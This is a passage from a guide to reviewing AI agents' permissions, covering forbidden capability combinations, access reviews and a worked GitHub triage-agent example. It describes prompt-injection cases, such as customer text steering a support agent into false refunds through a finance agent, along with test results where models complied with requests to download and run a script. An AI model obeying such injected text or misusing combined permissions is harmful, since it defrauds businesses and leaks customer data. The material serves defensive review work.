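The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent with no way to send anything out could still delete records or pay the wrong person. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

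In the notation above, *m* and *t* are both 3. An agent that needs all three properties must not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule takes its name from Google's Chromium browser project. As Willison notes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), Chromium's developers avoid combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code.

Meta gives three examples of agents that each give up one property:

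| Agent | Property it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | C | A person confirms every booking, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | B | Its browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts |
| Internal coding agent | A | Software filters what it reads by author, and a person reviews exceptions |

The support-desk agent has all three properties. Customers write the cases it reads, the cases and orders are private, and it can open any web address. Suppose the team limits it to the help centre's pages, shows drafts as plain text and keeps the approval step for emails. Those measures should deal with the trifecta, but the order login still allows changes, so a customer could write an instruction in a case to mark their own order as refunded. The Rule of Two covers this risk, unlike the trifecta. Saving a draft is also a change,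 but the rule allows it because a member of staff checks each draft before it goes out.

An agent may also switch properties during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection when it starts using internal systems. Because the web text is still in its context, it would also have to lose the ability to change internal records.

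### Where the rules are too loose or too strict

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) liked the rule but objected to the label because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters, not just private data, so an agent without B could change things only in a place like a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

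The reply mostly answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what the reviewer counts as sensitive. Suppose an agent reads public comments and publishes posts on the company's social media account. The reviewer should count the account as a sensitive system because a post can embarrass the company or mislead its customers. A team might otherwise say that the agent lacks B because it has no private data.

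The limit to one session leaves another gap, because an agent's memory can carry a stranger's instruction into a later session that has access to private data. Identity managers have a similar problem with rules that stop an employee from using two conflicting roles in the same session. As Groll explains, the employee can log out, log in again and use the other role. The reviewer should therefore treat memory as untrusted input if any session that writes to it reads untrusted text.

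Meta also says the rule doesn't cover excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, so the reviewer still has to look for permissions the agent doesn't need.

Others may find the rules too strict, because much of an agent's value comes from combining the three properties. An email assistant, for example, is of little use unless it can read strangers' messages, see the inbox and send replies. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background work where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

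The rules will also look too strict if models learn to resist prompt injection. In August 2026, Willison described a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic had commissioned. In this mode, software decides whether each action may go ahead. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded, which is encouraging, but they covered only 72 scenarios, and real attackers can keep adapting. An earlier paper, which Willison summarises, tested 12 defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their approach. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Willison also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

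The exception for human approval may be weaker than it looks. In an Anthropic study reported by Willison, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and, partway through the session, received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and support staff who approve a few emails a day may be more careful than testers approving a stream of commands. Still, the reviewer shouldn't treat an approval step as equivalent to removing a permission.

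### The subset check

Both rules can be written as the same calculation. Give each component of the agent, such as a tool or a skill, a set of capabilities *C*. The agent has the union of these sets:

*U* = *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ

A forbidden combination *F* is also a set of capabilities. The check flags the agent if

*F* ⊆ *U*

which means that the agent has every capability in *F*, whichever components they come from.

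For the support-desk agent, take two of its tools and the trifecta:

- *C*(read a case) = {private data, untrusted text}
- *C*(open a web page) = {untrusted text, way out}
- *F* = {private data, untrusted text, way out}

Neither tool has all of *F*, so both pass on their own. Their union is exactly *F*, so the check flags the agent.

The sets also help the team choose a fix. Limiting the agent to trusted websites would remove "untrusted text" from the second set but not from the first, because customers write the cases. Removing "way out" would work, as long as no other tool provides one. The reviewer should repeat the check after each change, using all the agent's tools.

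Checking all of an agent's tools together catches dangerous combinations that checking them in pairs can miss, and it takes less work. Suppose one tool reads a customer archive, another reads news sites and a third sends messages to a fixed outside partner. If each supplies one part of the trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out), every pair passes the check but the three together fail.

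Software can block a forbidden combination of permissions as well as report it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes giving an agent new permissions for each task. If a task seems to need both database access and a way to send email or web requests outside the company, the software removes the outside access. Noyan calls such rules "deterministic but coarse". Persuasion can't stop the software from applying them, but they would also stop an agent from comparing a product table with public prices online. Noyan has published 600 example tasks for testing the idea but hasn't yet tested the full system.

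### How often a flag is right

The subset check is only as good as the capability sets and the list of forbidden combinations. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the check performs on real skills, using a system called SkillReact.

Researchers downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They used software to search each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. They then listed ten forbidden combinations of two or three capabilities each.

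More than half of the skills (869) had a forbidden combination on their own. Wang and colleagues excluded these to find out what checking skills one at a time would miss. The other 651 were "individually safe" only in the sense that they had passed this check. They form 211,575 pairs, and the check flagged 47,075 (22.25%). In 72% of the flagged pairs, the two skills together could read files and send data out.

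Many of these flags were false alarms. A pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 hits, 20 for each combination. Two AI models judged each hit, then a person made the final decision and upheld 39. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

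The share varied between combinations. These are five of the ten:

| Forbidden combination | Share of all hits | Upheld by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and send data out | 42.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Read environment settings and send data out | 22.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Use credentials and send data out | 17.2% | 5 of 20 |
| Read environment settings and start programs | 1.5% | 9 of 20 |
| Accept network connections and start programs | 0.07% | 1 of 20 |

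Each row has only 20 hits, so the differences could be partly chance. But the most common combination was among the least reliable, which lowered the overall figure.

The 18.2% is a share of hits, not of flagged pairs. Wang and colleagues also estimate that about 4% of all pairs carry a real risk, but this estimate assumes that several hits on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together.

There were two main kinds of false alarm. In one, the software attributed a capability to a skill that lacked it, perhaps because of a phrase such as "no API keys needed". In the other, both capabilities were real, but no plausible use of the skills would lead to the harm.

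The audit had only one human judge, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, and the judge never overruled them when they agreed. Either the models were right in all 159 cases or the judge relied on them too much, and the study doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with a second auditor who doesn't see the verdicts.

The audit also covered only flagged pairs, so it doesn't show how many real risks the check missed. When an AI model separately labelled 50 of the skills, its labels for file reading matched the software's hardly more often than chance would predict. File reading is part of the most common combination, so the check may have missed some dangerous pairs.

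### What the false alarms cost

If 18.2% of hits are real risks, a reviewer must check about five or six hits to find one. If an agent has ten skills typical of the 651, they form 45 pairs, and the check would flag about ten of those pairs. The flagged pairs would produce about 17 hits, about three of them real. At ten minutes per hit, the reviewer would spend nearly three hours, mostly on false alarms.

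That seems worthwhile for an agent with access to customers' records, since one real finding might prevent a serious leak. It is harder to justify for an agent that only sorts public documents. A reviewer who dismisses several hits in a row may also stop reading them carefully and dismiss a real one.

The reviewer can save time by checking the capabilities before looking at the hits. If the software wrongly lists one skill as able to send data out, correcting that entry may remove half a dozen hits. A reviewer who has already tested each tool and credential should have few such errors to correct. Identifying the remaining false alarms requires judgement about how the agent will be used, and the builders can often help.

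Wang and colleagues also propose running the check, which takes less than a millisecond, whenever someone installs a new skill. The software blocks the installation if the skill would complete one of the most serious combinations, and shows a warning if it would complete a less serious one. A second report lists which existing skills combine with the new one.

As designed, the block and the warning apply only to combinations that the agent didn't already have. Suppose a team has accepted that its agent can read files and send data out, because it can send data only through a tool that writes to one partner. If someone later adds a skill that can send data anywhere, the first check allows it because the combination isn't new. The second report might not show it either if the tool that reads files can also send data out. The team should therefore record the exact route it accepted and review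 any new component that supplies one of the same capabilities.

### What the model does with a combination

A forbidden combination makes an attack possible, but the model still has to carry it out. Wang and colleagues tested this with a request to download a script from the internet and run it, a common way to install malicious software. They gave the same request to six models from companies other than Anthropic and changed only the skills in the models' instructions.

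| Skills installed | Times the models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of a flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and the models complied no more often with the flagged pair than with two unrelated skills. How an agent uses the access its permissions give it therefore depends on the model. The models in this test had no tools and only wrote a response, so a model that complied did not download anything.

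In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same permissions in every attempt and recorded the commands each model tried to run. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to download and run the script in all nine attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 tried only to download it in eight attempts and refused in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times.

The reviewer should judge the combination as though a less careful model might one day use it, even if the team's current model refuses such requests. Teams often change models to save money or get better results, and in this test a change from Sonnet to Haiku would have turned nine refusals into nine attempts.

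These tests don't show much about prompt injection, because the request came openly from the user. In a smaller set of 27 trials with injected instructions, none of the Claude models tried the forbidden action. All of these models are now out of date. The control with no skills included no Claude models, so Haiku might have responded differently to it.

### Paths that run through two agents

Separation of duties works partly because two people have to conspire to commit fraud. Fraud can get past two agents without a conspiracy. If a customer's message misleads one agent, that agent may write the false claim into a file that the other trusts.

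*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes how to find these paths from permissions alone. One agent can influence another if it can write somewhere that the other reads. If two agents can message each other, Parisel assumes influence goes both ways, because a reply can also carry injected text.

Suppose the company changes its support-desk agent so that it can request refunds, and a second agent in the finance department approves them:

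| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customers' cases | Case summaries, refund requests |
| Finance agent | Case summaries, payment records | Refund approvals |

Reviewers who check each agent separately might pass both, because the support agent can't pay a refund without approval and the finance agent reads only internal files. But a customer can write in a case that a manager has already agreed to a refund. The support agent can repeat this claim in its summary, and the finance agent can read the summary and approve the payment. Parisel calls this "decision manipulation", because an agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it.

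To find it, Parisel adds up everything an agent can do and everything that can be done by the agents it influences, directly or through others. The total is the agent's "effective autonomy". For the support agent, it is:

{read cases, write summaries, request refunds} ∪ {read summaries, read payment records, approve refunds}

The reviewer can run the subset check on this larger set. If the company's conflict matrix forbids one person from both requesting and approving a refund, the check flags the support agent, even though neither agent has both permissions by itself.

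In a company with many agents, almost everything may be connected, so Parisel keeps only the connections that span distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is

*d* = *s* × 2^−(2*k* + 1)

where *s* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with how sensitive the resources are, and *k* is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both. The whole company has depth 0, a department has depth 1, and so on. The strength of a connection is the largest distance between anything the first agent writes and anything the second agent reads.

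In the example, the summaries belong to support and the payment records to finance, so *k* = 0. If *s* = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875, and with a threshold of 0.5 the model keeps the connection. If both agents and all their files belonged to one department, *k* would be 1 and the distance would be 1.75 × ⅛, or about 0.22. The model would then drop the connection, although the customer could get a false refund in the same way. A company with few agents could set the threshold to zero and check every connection.

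The model can also raise false alarms, so the reviewer has to check which way information travels. For example, the support agent's effective autonomy includes reading payment records, but the finance agent never writes anything that the support agent reads. The records therefore have no path back to the support agent, and it can't leak them.

Parisel's model is a theoretical screen that nobody has validated in the field. The paper's only worked example is an invented company with ten agents, and the paper leaves to future work the question of how many flags would be correct. The model also depends on people to describe the organisation, label its sensitive resources and record who approves what, so a missing entry could hide a path.

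Reviewers can easily apply the basic idea without the formula by asking, for each place an agent writes to, which other agents read it and what those agents can do. In the refund example, the finance agent could check the order and delivery records itself and treat the summary as an unverified claim. The support agent must not be able to edit those records, or the same problem would return.

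## Deciding on each entry and reviewing again after launch

After the reviewer has questioned every entry and checked the combinations, somebody has to decide which permissions the agent gets. Organisations make the same kind of decision about their employees through access recertification. Studies of that process show fairly clearly how such decisions go wrong, though they looked at access for people rather than agents.

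### How access recertification works

According to Groll, an employee's supervisor usually confirms or revokes each access right, but someone responsible for the right itself, such as an application's administrator, may do it instead. Organisations run these reviews as regular campaigns and keep the results for auditors.

If a company copied this arrangement for agents, the agent's owner would make the decisions. The owner usually wants the agent to launch, so it is better if the owner answers questions and an independent reviewer decides.

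Several rules require recertification. An EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires financial firms to update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. They must also withdraw access without undue delay when it is no longer necessary. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires them to review user accounts at least every six months, according to Microsoft. NIST's catalogue of controls lets each organisation decide how often to review. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the need for a privilege may change with the organisation's work, its technology or the threats it faces.

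An agent's login is most like an application or system account, which PCI DSS treats separately. Under requirement 7.2.5.1, which Cloudaware reproduces, the organisation uses a risk analysis to decide how often to review these accounts, and management confirms that their access is still appropriate. According to WithPCI, the review is meant to find excessive rights that remain after a system's functions change. This suits agents well because an agent's job can change whenever somebody edits its instructions.

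### Five difficulties

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and identified five difficulties. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, explain them in more detail:

- Scale: a large organisation may need hundreds of reviewers to check hundreds of thousands of rights.
- Lack of knowledge, which Jaferian and colleagues call technical complexity: many rights have obscure names, and reviewers tend to keep what they don't understand.
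- Frequency: reviewing access isn't a manager's main job, but the requests keep coming. Some organisations that need only a yearly review run one every quarter, in case too few people take part.
- Human error: people make mistakes when they work through long lists by hand.
- Exceptional cases: an employee who is covering for a colleague on leave may have rights that look wrong to anyone who doesn't know this.

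Scale is less of a problem for a single agent, whose table may have a dozen rows. But a company with 200 such agents has 2,400 rows, and its reviewers have the same problem as the managers. Lack of knowledge may be a worse problem when reviewing agents, because the reviewer has to understand each tool as well as the role behind its login.

A better display helps reviewers work faster, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Jaferian and colleagues designed a display called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in five of seven scenarios. Accuracy improved in one task and got worse in another.

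### Reviewers approve almost everything

In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to detect poor decisions after a review. They used data from one quarterly campaign at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. In the version that Groll reprints, 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. The reviewers kept 93.9% of the rights, revoked 1.2% (887 rights) and left 4.8% undecided.

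Baumer and colleagues asked ten identity management specialists what share of rights in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive. The average answer was 22.8%.

Suppose a company has 1,000 rights and the specialists are correct, so 228 are excessive. If its reviewers revoke 1.2%, they remove 12. Even if all 12 were excessive, 216 excessive rights would remain, about 22% of the 988 left. If some of the 12 revocations were mistakes, more of the excessive rights would remain.

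The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the specialists were estimating for organisations in general and this company's earlier campaigns may have already removed many excessive rights. But even if only 11.4% of the 1,000 rights were excessive, half the specialists' figure, at least 102 of those 114 would remain after the 12 revocations. The revocations could have removed at least half of the excessive rights only if no more than 24 of the 1,000 were excessive at the start.

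Groll and colleagues also used software to find specific mistakes. It learned from each reviewer's decisions, predicted what that reviewer would have decided in cases assigned to other reviewers, and flagged approvals that contradicted the predictions. With a strict setting, it flagged 33 approvals out of about 36,000 decisions, and experts at the partner companies agreed that 30 were wrong. In one case, a manager had revoked some of the rights of two former employees, but an administrator who didn't know they had left approved four others. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

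The first version of this software predicted approval almost every time, because nearly all the decisions it had learned from were approvals. An organisation that trains an AI model on its past permission reviews could easily have the same problem.

Reviewers also have a reason to approve. As Baumer and colleagues point out, people quickly notice a mistaken revocation, and the reviewer alone is responsible for it. A mistaken approval has no immediate effect, and everyone who approved the right earlier shares the responsibility.

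### An experiment with known right answers

In real organizations, nobody knows exactly which rights are excessive, so reviewers' accuracy is hard to measure. Baumer and colleagues therefore invented a marketing department with three teams and gave 102 students a one-page description of each team's work. Each student reviewed the same 160 rights, 80 necessary and 80 excessive.

They used two measures. The false discovery rate is the share of granted rights that are excessive:

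false discovery rate = excessive rights still granted ÷ all rights still granted

At the start this was 80 ÷ 160 = 50%. A reviewer could bring it down by revoking nearly everything, which would stop people from working. Balanced accuracy therefore also takes necessary rights into account:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of necessary rights granted + share of unnecessary rights withheld)

At the start, the department's staff had 80 of the 312 possible rights they didn't need and lacked the other 232. They also had every right they needed, so balanced accuracy was ½ × (100% + 232/312), or 87.2%. Revoking every right would have lowered it to 50%. Because the starting value was so high, even a useful review can raise balanced accuracy by only a few points.

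On average, the students reduced the share of excessive rights from 50% to 21.6% and raised balanced accuracy to 91.2%. That means they removed roughly 61 of the 80 excessive rights and about nine of the 80 necessary ones.

Baumer and colleagues also tested whether a preselected answer would help. They divided the students into three groups of 34, and anyone could change the preselected answer:

| Preselected answer | Rights revoked (80 would be correct) | Excessive share afterwards | Balanced accuracy | Minutes taken |
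|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.0% | 91.9% | 26 |
| Keep | 66.1 | 20.8% | 92.3% | 19 |
| Revoke | 77.2 | 22.9% | 89.4% | 21 |

Preselecting "revoke" led to more revocations, but the additional ones were often wrong, and accuracy did not improve. Accuracy differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the study was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Both kinds of preselection made the task less tiring but also made it easier to do nothing. One student in each of these two groups seems to have accepted the preselected answer for all 160 rights.

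Taking longer didn't generally make students more accurate, but rushing probably did some harm. The six who finished within six minutes, which is just over two seconds per access right, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%.

### Why real reviews are harder

The students had a one-page description of what each team did, and they could in principle work out every answer from it. Managers reviewing real access rarely have such a description. The students also had only 160 rights to check, and they didn't risk annoying colleagues or contradicting previous approvals.

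Half of the rights the students reviewed were excessive, so revoking was correct as often as keeping. If fewer rights were excessive, a larger share of the revocations would be mistakes. If the students made errors at the same rates in the company where 228 of 1,000 rights were excessive, they would remove about 173 excessive rights and 85 necessary ones, so a third of their revocations would interrupt somebody's work. After a few complaints about this, a manager might reasonably become more cautious about revoking rights.

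A permission review for an agent can resemble the experiment more than the field case if the reviewer has a written statement of the task. For the support-desk agent, the statement could be half a page explaining how it summarises cases, checks delivery dates and drafts replies. But even with a complete description, the students left about a quarter of the excessive rights in place, so a written statement does not guarantee that a reviewer will remove them all.

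### Summaries of what a policy allows

The reviewer also has to understand the access settings. Cloud providers let customers write access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or deny requests. One rule might let everybody read every file, while a second denies access to all files except those in two folders. The reviewer has to combine the two rules to find out what people can read, and real policies may have many more rules.

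Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a program called PolicySummarizer for this. It converts the policy into a mathematical description of every request that it allows, then produces an exact but often unreadable pattern of the permitted file names. An AI model writes a shorter version, and the program checks how closely the two match:

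similarity = names that fit both patterns ÷ names that fit either pattern

If the similarity between the model's version and the exact pattern is below a limit the user sets, the program shows the exact pattern instead. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a similarity of 1 for important reviews. The check matters because, for 27 of 546 policies for Amazon's cloud, the model's version had almost nothing in common with the exact pattern.

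They then asked 41 graduate students and software engineers to audit policies, first from the raw text and then with the program:

| Task | Correct from the raw text | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything that a policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Name one file location it shouldn't allow | 71% | 85% |
| Say what access a rewritten policy adds | 44% | 95% |
| Say what access a rewritten policy removes | 39% | 93% |

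The improvement in the second row was not statistically significant. Everyone did the tasks with the raw text first and then repeated them, so practice may explain some of the gains. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice is unlikely to explain most of them.

In the last two tasks, the rewritten policy allowed exactly what the old one did, so the correct answer was "nothing". Many people reading the raw text reported changes that didn't exist. These two rows show that summaries prevent false alarms, but they don't show that summaries help people notice a newly added permission. The first row is better evidence that summaries help with this, because the policy contained a broad rule among several restrictive ones, and 16 of the 41 participants failed to describe its full effect from the raw text.

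Asking an AI model to explain the policy on its own is riskier. Vatsa and colleagues gave models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models correctly predicted the outcome for only 59% to 68% of requests, although their explanations were fluent and consistent. These models are now old and newer ones probably do better, but it is still safer for a reviewer to have software calculate the permissions and a model explain them in plain language.

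### Five possible decisions

For each entry in the agent's table, the reviewer can choose one or more of these outcomes:

- **Grant** the permission as it stands.
- **Narrow** it to fewer actions or resources.
- **Gate** it, so that a person or a separate system must allow each use.
- **Time-limit** it, so that it ends on a set date or soon after each task.
- **Refuse** it.

It makes sense to consider refusal first. If the builders can't name a step that needs the permission, the reviewer refuses it. Otherwise, the reviewer narrows it as far as the task permits and asks whether the agent needs it indefinitely. The reviewer then adds a gate if a mistake with the remaining permission would be serious or hard to undo. Gates come last because each one takes up somebody's time, and people who see too many approval requests may stop reading them.

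These might be the decisions for the support-desk agent. Suppose that the company is also moving to a new case system, so the agent needs the old archive for a while:

| Permission | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read a case | Narrow | Only the case that a member of staff has open |
| Read an order | Narrow | Only the dates and amounts |
| Change an order | Refuse | No step needs it |
| Save a draft | Grant | Staff check each draft as plain text |
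| Send an email | Gate | A person approves each message |
| Open a web page | Narrow | Only the help centre's pages |
| Read the old archive | Narrow and time-limit | Closed cases only, until 31 March |

After deciding on each entry, the reviewer should check the combinations again, since a grant that looks harmless may complete a forbidden combination. If the agent can't do its job without one, the reviewer may have to refuse the whole design and ask the team to split it up.

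The reviewer will sometimes be wrong, so a named person should be able to overrule a decision. *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) reports that people who decide on access lean toward business or security interests, depending on their perspective and circumstances. A security engineer may refuse something the support desk needs, while a product manager may approve something dangerous. The person who can overrule shouldn't be whoever promised the launch date. The EU regulation for financial firms similarly requires the people who approve a system change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out.

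Whoever overrules the reviewer must record their name, the date, the reason and when the exception ends. The reason should be specific enough for a later reviewer to check whether it is still true, such as "Staff reconcile refunds on the first Monday of each month and need the agent to mark them as paid". "The business needs it" isn't useful because it could apply to anything. It also helps to count how often each person overrules the reviewer, because the review is having little effect if the same person overrules most refusals.

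### Rules for making the decisions

None of the studies above had people review an agent's permissions, so every rule here is carried over from employee access or cloud policies. Some have at least had a direct test there, while others are inferences:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show a calculated summary of what each login allows | Tested with 41 people on cloud policies, always after the raw text |
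| Don't rely on a preselected "refuse" to improve decisions | Tested with 102 students, with no gain in accuracy |
| Give the reviewer a written purpose for each entry | Inferred, because every student had the case description and no group went without it |
| Review few entries in one sitting | Inferred from a link between longer reviews and frustration |
| Show when the agent last used each permission | Advice from practice |
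| Ask for a second opinion on very fast reviews | Inferred from six students |

A reviewer might reasonably cover 20 or 30 entries at most in one sitting, though no study establishes a number. Baumer and colleagues suggest dividing long reviews into meaningful groups. For an agent, the reviewer could start with the entries that involve customer data, then move to those that let the agent send or change something.

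Requiring a written reason for every approval can easily become a formality instead of slowing reviewers down. One specialist in Baumer and colleagues' study had tried it, and a reviewer typed question marks into every box. Requiring reasons only for risky entries may work better. The reviewer would then not have to explain why an agent can save drafts, but would have to explain why it can email strangers.

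There is still a reasonable case for refusing permissions by default before launch, even though preselecting "revoke" didn't improve the students' accuracy. Tests usually expose a wrongly refused permission, which the team can ask for back the same afternoon, but they don't usually expose a wrongly granted one. After launch, a mistaken refusal can leave customers waiting, so it is better to make the strict decisions early.

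If an AI model suggests the decisions, its suggestions will probably influence the reviewer. When Baumer and colleagues regrouped their results by whether the preselected answer was correct, the excessive share was 17.8% with correct suggestions and 23.8% with wrong ones. The students didn't always accept the suggestions, since the first figure would otherwise have been zero. But it would be sensible for the reviewer to make a first decision before seeing the model's.

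### What should trigger another review

An agent rarely stays as it was on the day of its review. Four kinds of change should prompt another one:

- The agent gets a new tool, or a new version of a tool that can do more.
- A credential gets a wider scope, or someone removes a gate.
- The team changes the model. The permissions stay the same, but a different model may use them differently.
- The agent starts to read a new source of data. This may expose it to text from strangers or give it more private information to leak.

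Software can detect most changes of the first two kinds. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends automatically alerting the security team whenever an agent's permissions change. Without an alert, the team may not discover an unauthorised change until the next scheduled review, weeks or months later.

The other two are easier to miss because they can happen without a permission change, so no permission alert would go off. A new model may be a one-line edit in the harness. A new data source may be a set of supplier contracts that somebody moves into a folder the agent could already read. The team should therefore have to answer a question about both before each release.

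Some changes will get past all of this, so the organisation also needs scheduled reviews. AWS advises matching the interval to the risk, with frequent reviews for agents that have broad permissions, write access to live data or tools that can change things, and fewer for agents that only provide information. Its list of common mistakes includes reviewing every agent on the same schedule and reviewing only once a year or after an incident.

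AWS doesn't say what "frequent" means. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of checking employees' high-risk access every quarter. Reviewing the support-desk agent every quarter and an agent that only searches public documents once a year seems a sensible starting point. Reviewers who see the same list every month will probably stop reading it, so it may be better to react quickly to changes and do full reviews less often.

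### Reviewing only what has changed

Most repeat reviews can be short. Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting some reviews to rights that are new or have changed. The reviewer compares the agent's effective permissions at the last review, *E*₁, with its current ones, *E*₂:

- added = *E*₂ ∖ *E*₁
- removed = *E*₁ ∖ *E*₂

The reviewer should compare what the settings allow, not their text. PolicySummarizer's participants found that two policies can look different and allow the same things. A small edit can also allow far more, such as replacing one table's name with a symbol that stands for all tables.

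This method has two gaps. A new permission can form a forbidden combination with an old one, so the combination check still has to cover all permissions. The task can also shrink while the permissions stay the same. If the support desk stops answering questions about deliveries, the agent no longer needs to read orders, but a comparison of *E*₁ and *E*₂ will show no change. The reviewer should therefore begin the scheduled full review by asking the owner what the agent does now.

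### Removing unused permissions

After launch, the reviewer has a record of what the agent has used. AWS recommends software that compares an agent's permissions with its activity logs and lists the permissions it hasn't used. AWS also advises reviewing the findings every week, starting with the most serious, and turning them into assigned work, because otherwise people treat them as information and don't act on them.

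The observation period needs to be long enough to include rare jobs. If staff reconcile refunds once a month, two weeks of logs will make the permission for that job look unnecessary. The logs must record reads as well as changes, or every read permission will appear unused. AWS keeps people involved in this decision because software can't tell whether an unused permission will be needed for upcoming work.

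Regular use of a permission is fairly good evidence that an employee needs it, but weaker evidence that an agent does, because an agent may use a broad tool when a narrow one would have been enough. The reviewer should look at what the agent did with the permission and check whether a narrower one would cover it. For instance, if the agent's file tool can open a whole drive but has only opened one folder, the team can limit it to that folder.

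A cautious team can first disable a permission, then delete it a month later if nothing has broken. The person on call should know how to restore that one permission. Otherwise, someone fixing an urgent failure may grant a broader role instead.

### Checking that a revocation worked

After a decision to revoke a permission, somebody still has to change the settings. Even then, the agent may have the same permission from another source.

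In an example, *ResidualAuth* (2026) describes an administrator who allows a manager to use a messaging channel and to pass that permission on. The manager gives it to an agent, which then receives a second grant for the same channel from either the manager or the administrator. Until the administrator revokes the manager's permission, the agent's permissions look identical in both cases. After that, the agent can still post only if the second grant came directly from the administrator, because a grant from the manager depended on the revoked permission.

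The support-desk agent could have this problem if its database login belongs to two roles that both allow changes to orders. If the team removes the permission from one role and marks the finding as closed, the agent can still change orders through the other. So the reviewer should list every source of a permission before revoking it, then use the agent's credential to try to change a dummy order and confirm that the database rejects the attempt. It also helps to repeat the test in a session opened before the permission was revoked, because some systems check permissions only at login.

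The reviewer should record the result of this test next to the decision and keep the finding open until the action fails. The same applies when the company retires an agent. Turning off the harness stops the agent, but anybody with a copy of its keys may still be able to use them, so the team should revoke each credential and confirm that it no longer works.

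## A worked review of an issue-triage agent

A software company has a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. The company builds an agent that reads each new issue, adds labels such as "bug" or "documentation", and posts a comment asking for any missing details. The company is fictional, but the tools and access settings are GitHub's real ones.

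The team connected the agent to GitHub's MCP server, which offers GitHub's functions as tools, and left the default tools on. A developer used a personal account to create the agent's access token, which works like a password for software. The token is a "classic" one, the older of GitHub's two types, with the "repo" scope. In this example, the developer can access 60 repositories, 45 of them private, and the agent runs unattended, with no other tools and no memory between issues. The reviewer is a security engineer who reports to a different manager.

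### What the team granted

The reviewer first asks for the task in writing: "When someone opens an issue in the public repository, read it, apply labels from our list of twelve, and post one comment if details are missing." The reviewer then uses the agent's token to request the live tool list.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* counts about 40 tools under this kind of token, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can access. This matches GitHub's own documentation (GitHub, 2026), which lists the scope each tool requires. In the June release, a classic token with only the "repo" scope gets 39 of the default tools, 16 of which can write. These counts may differ slightly in later releases.

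Here is a shortened manifest, with the tools in groups:

| Tools | Number | Able to write | What they allow | Purpose the team gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List issues, read an issue, write an issue, add a comment | 4 | 2 | Read, create and edit issues, and comment on them | Triage |
| Other issue tools | 4 | 1 | Search issues, look up labels and types, rearrange sub-issues | None |
| Pull request tools | 10 | 7 | Open, edit, review and merge proposed code changes | None |
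| Repository tools | 19 | 6 | Read, change and delete files, create branches and repositories | "It might need to look at the code" |
| Account and user lookup | 2 | 0 | See the token owner's profile, search for users | None |
| **Total** | **39** | **16** | | |

The remaining columns are the same for every row. The tools work in all 60 repositories, the token never expires, and no control limits the agent to the public repository.

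The token also allows actions that none of these tools perform. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the "repo" scope covers a repository's collaborators, its webhooks (which send automatic notices to other systems) and team memberships in an organisation. The agent has no tool for inviting a collaborator, but someone who stole the token could invite one if the developer has that right. The reviewer therefore gives the token its own entry in the manifest.

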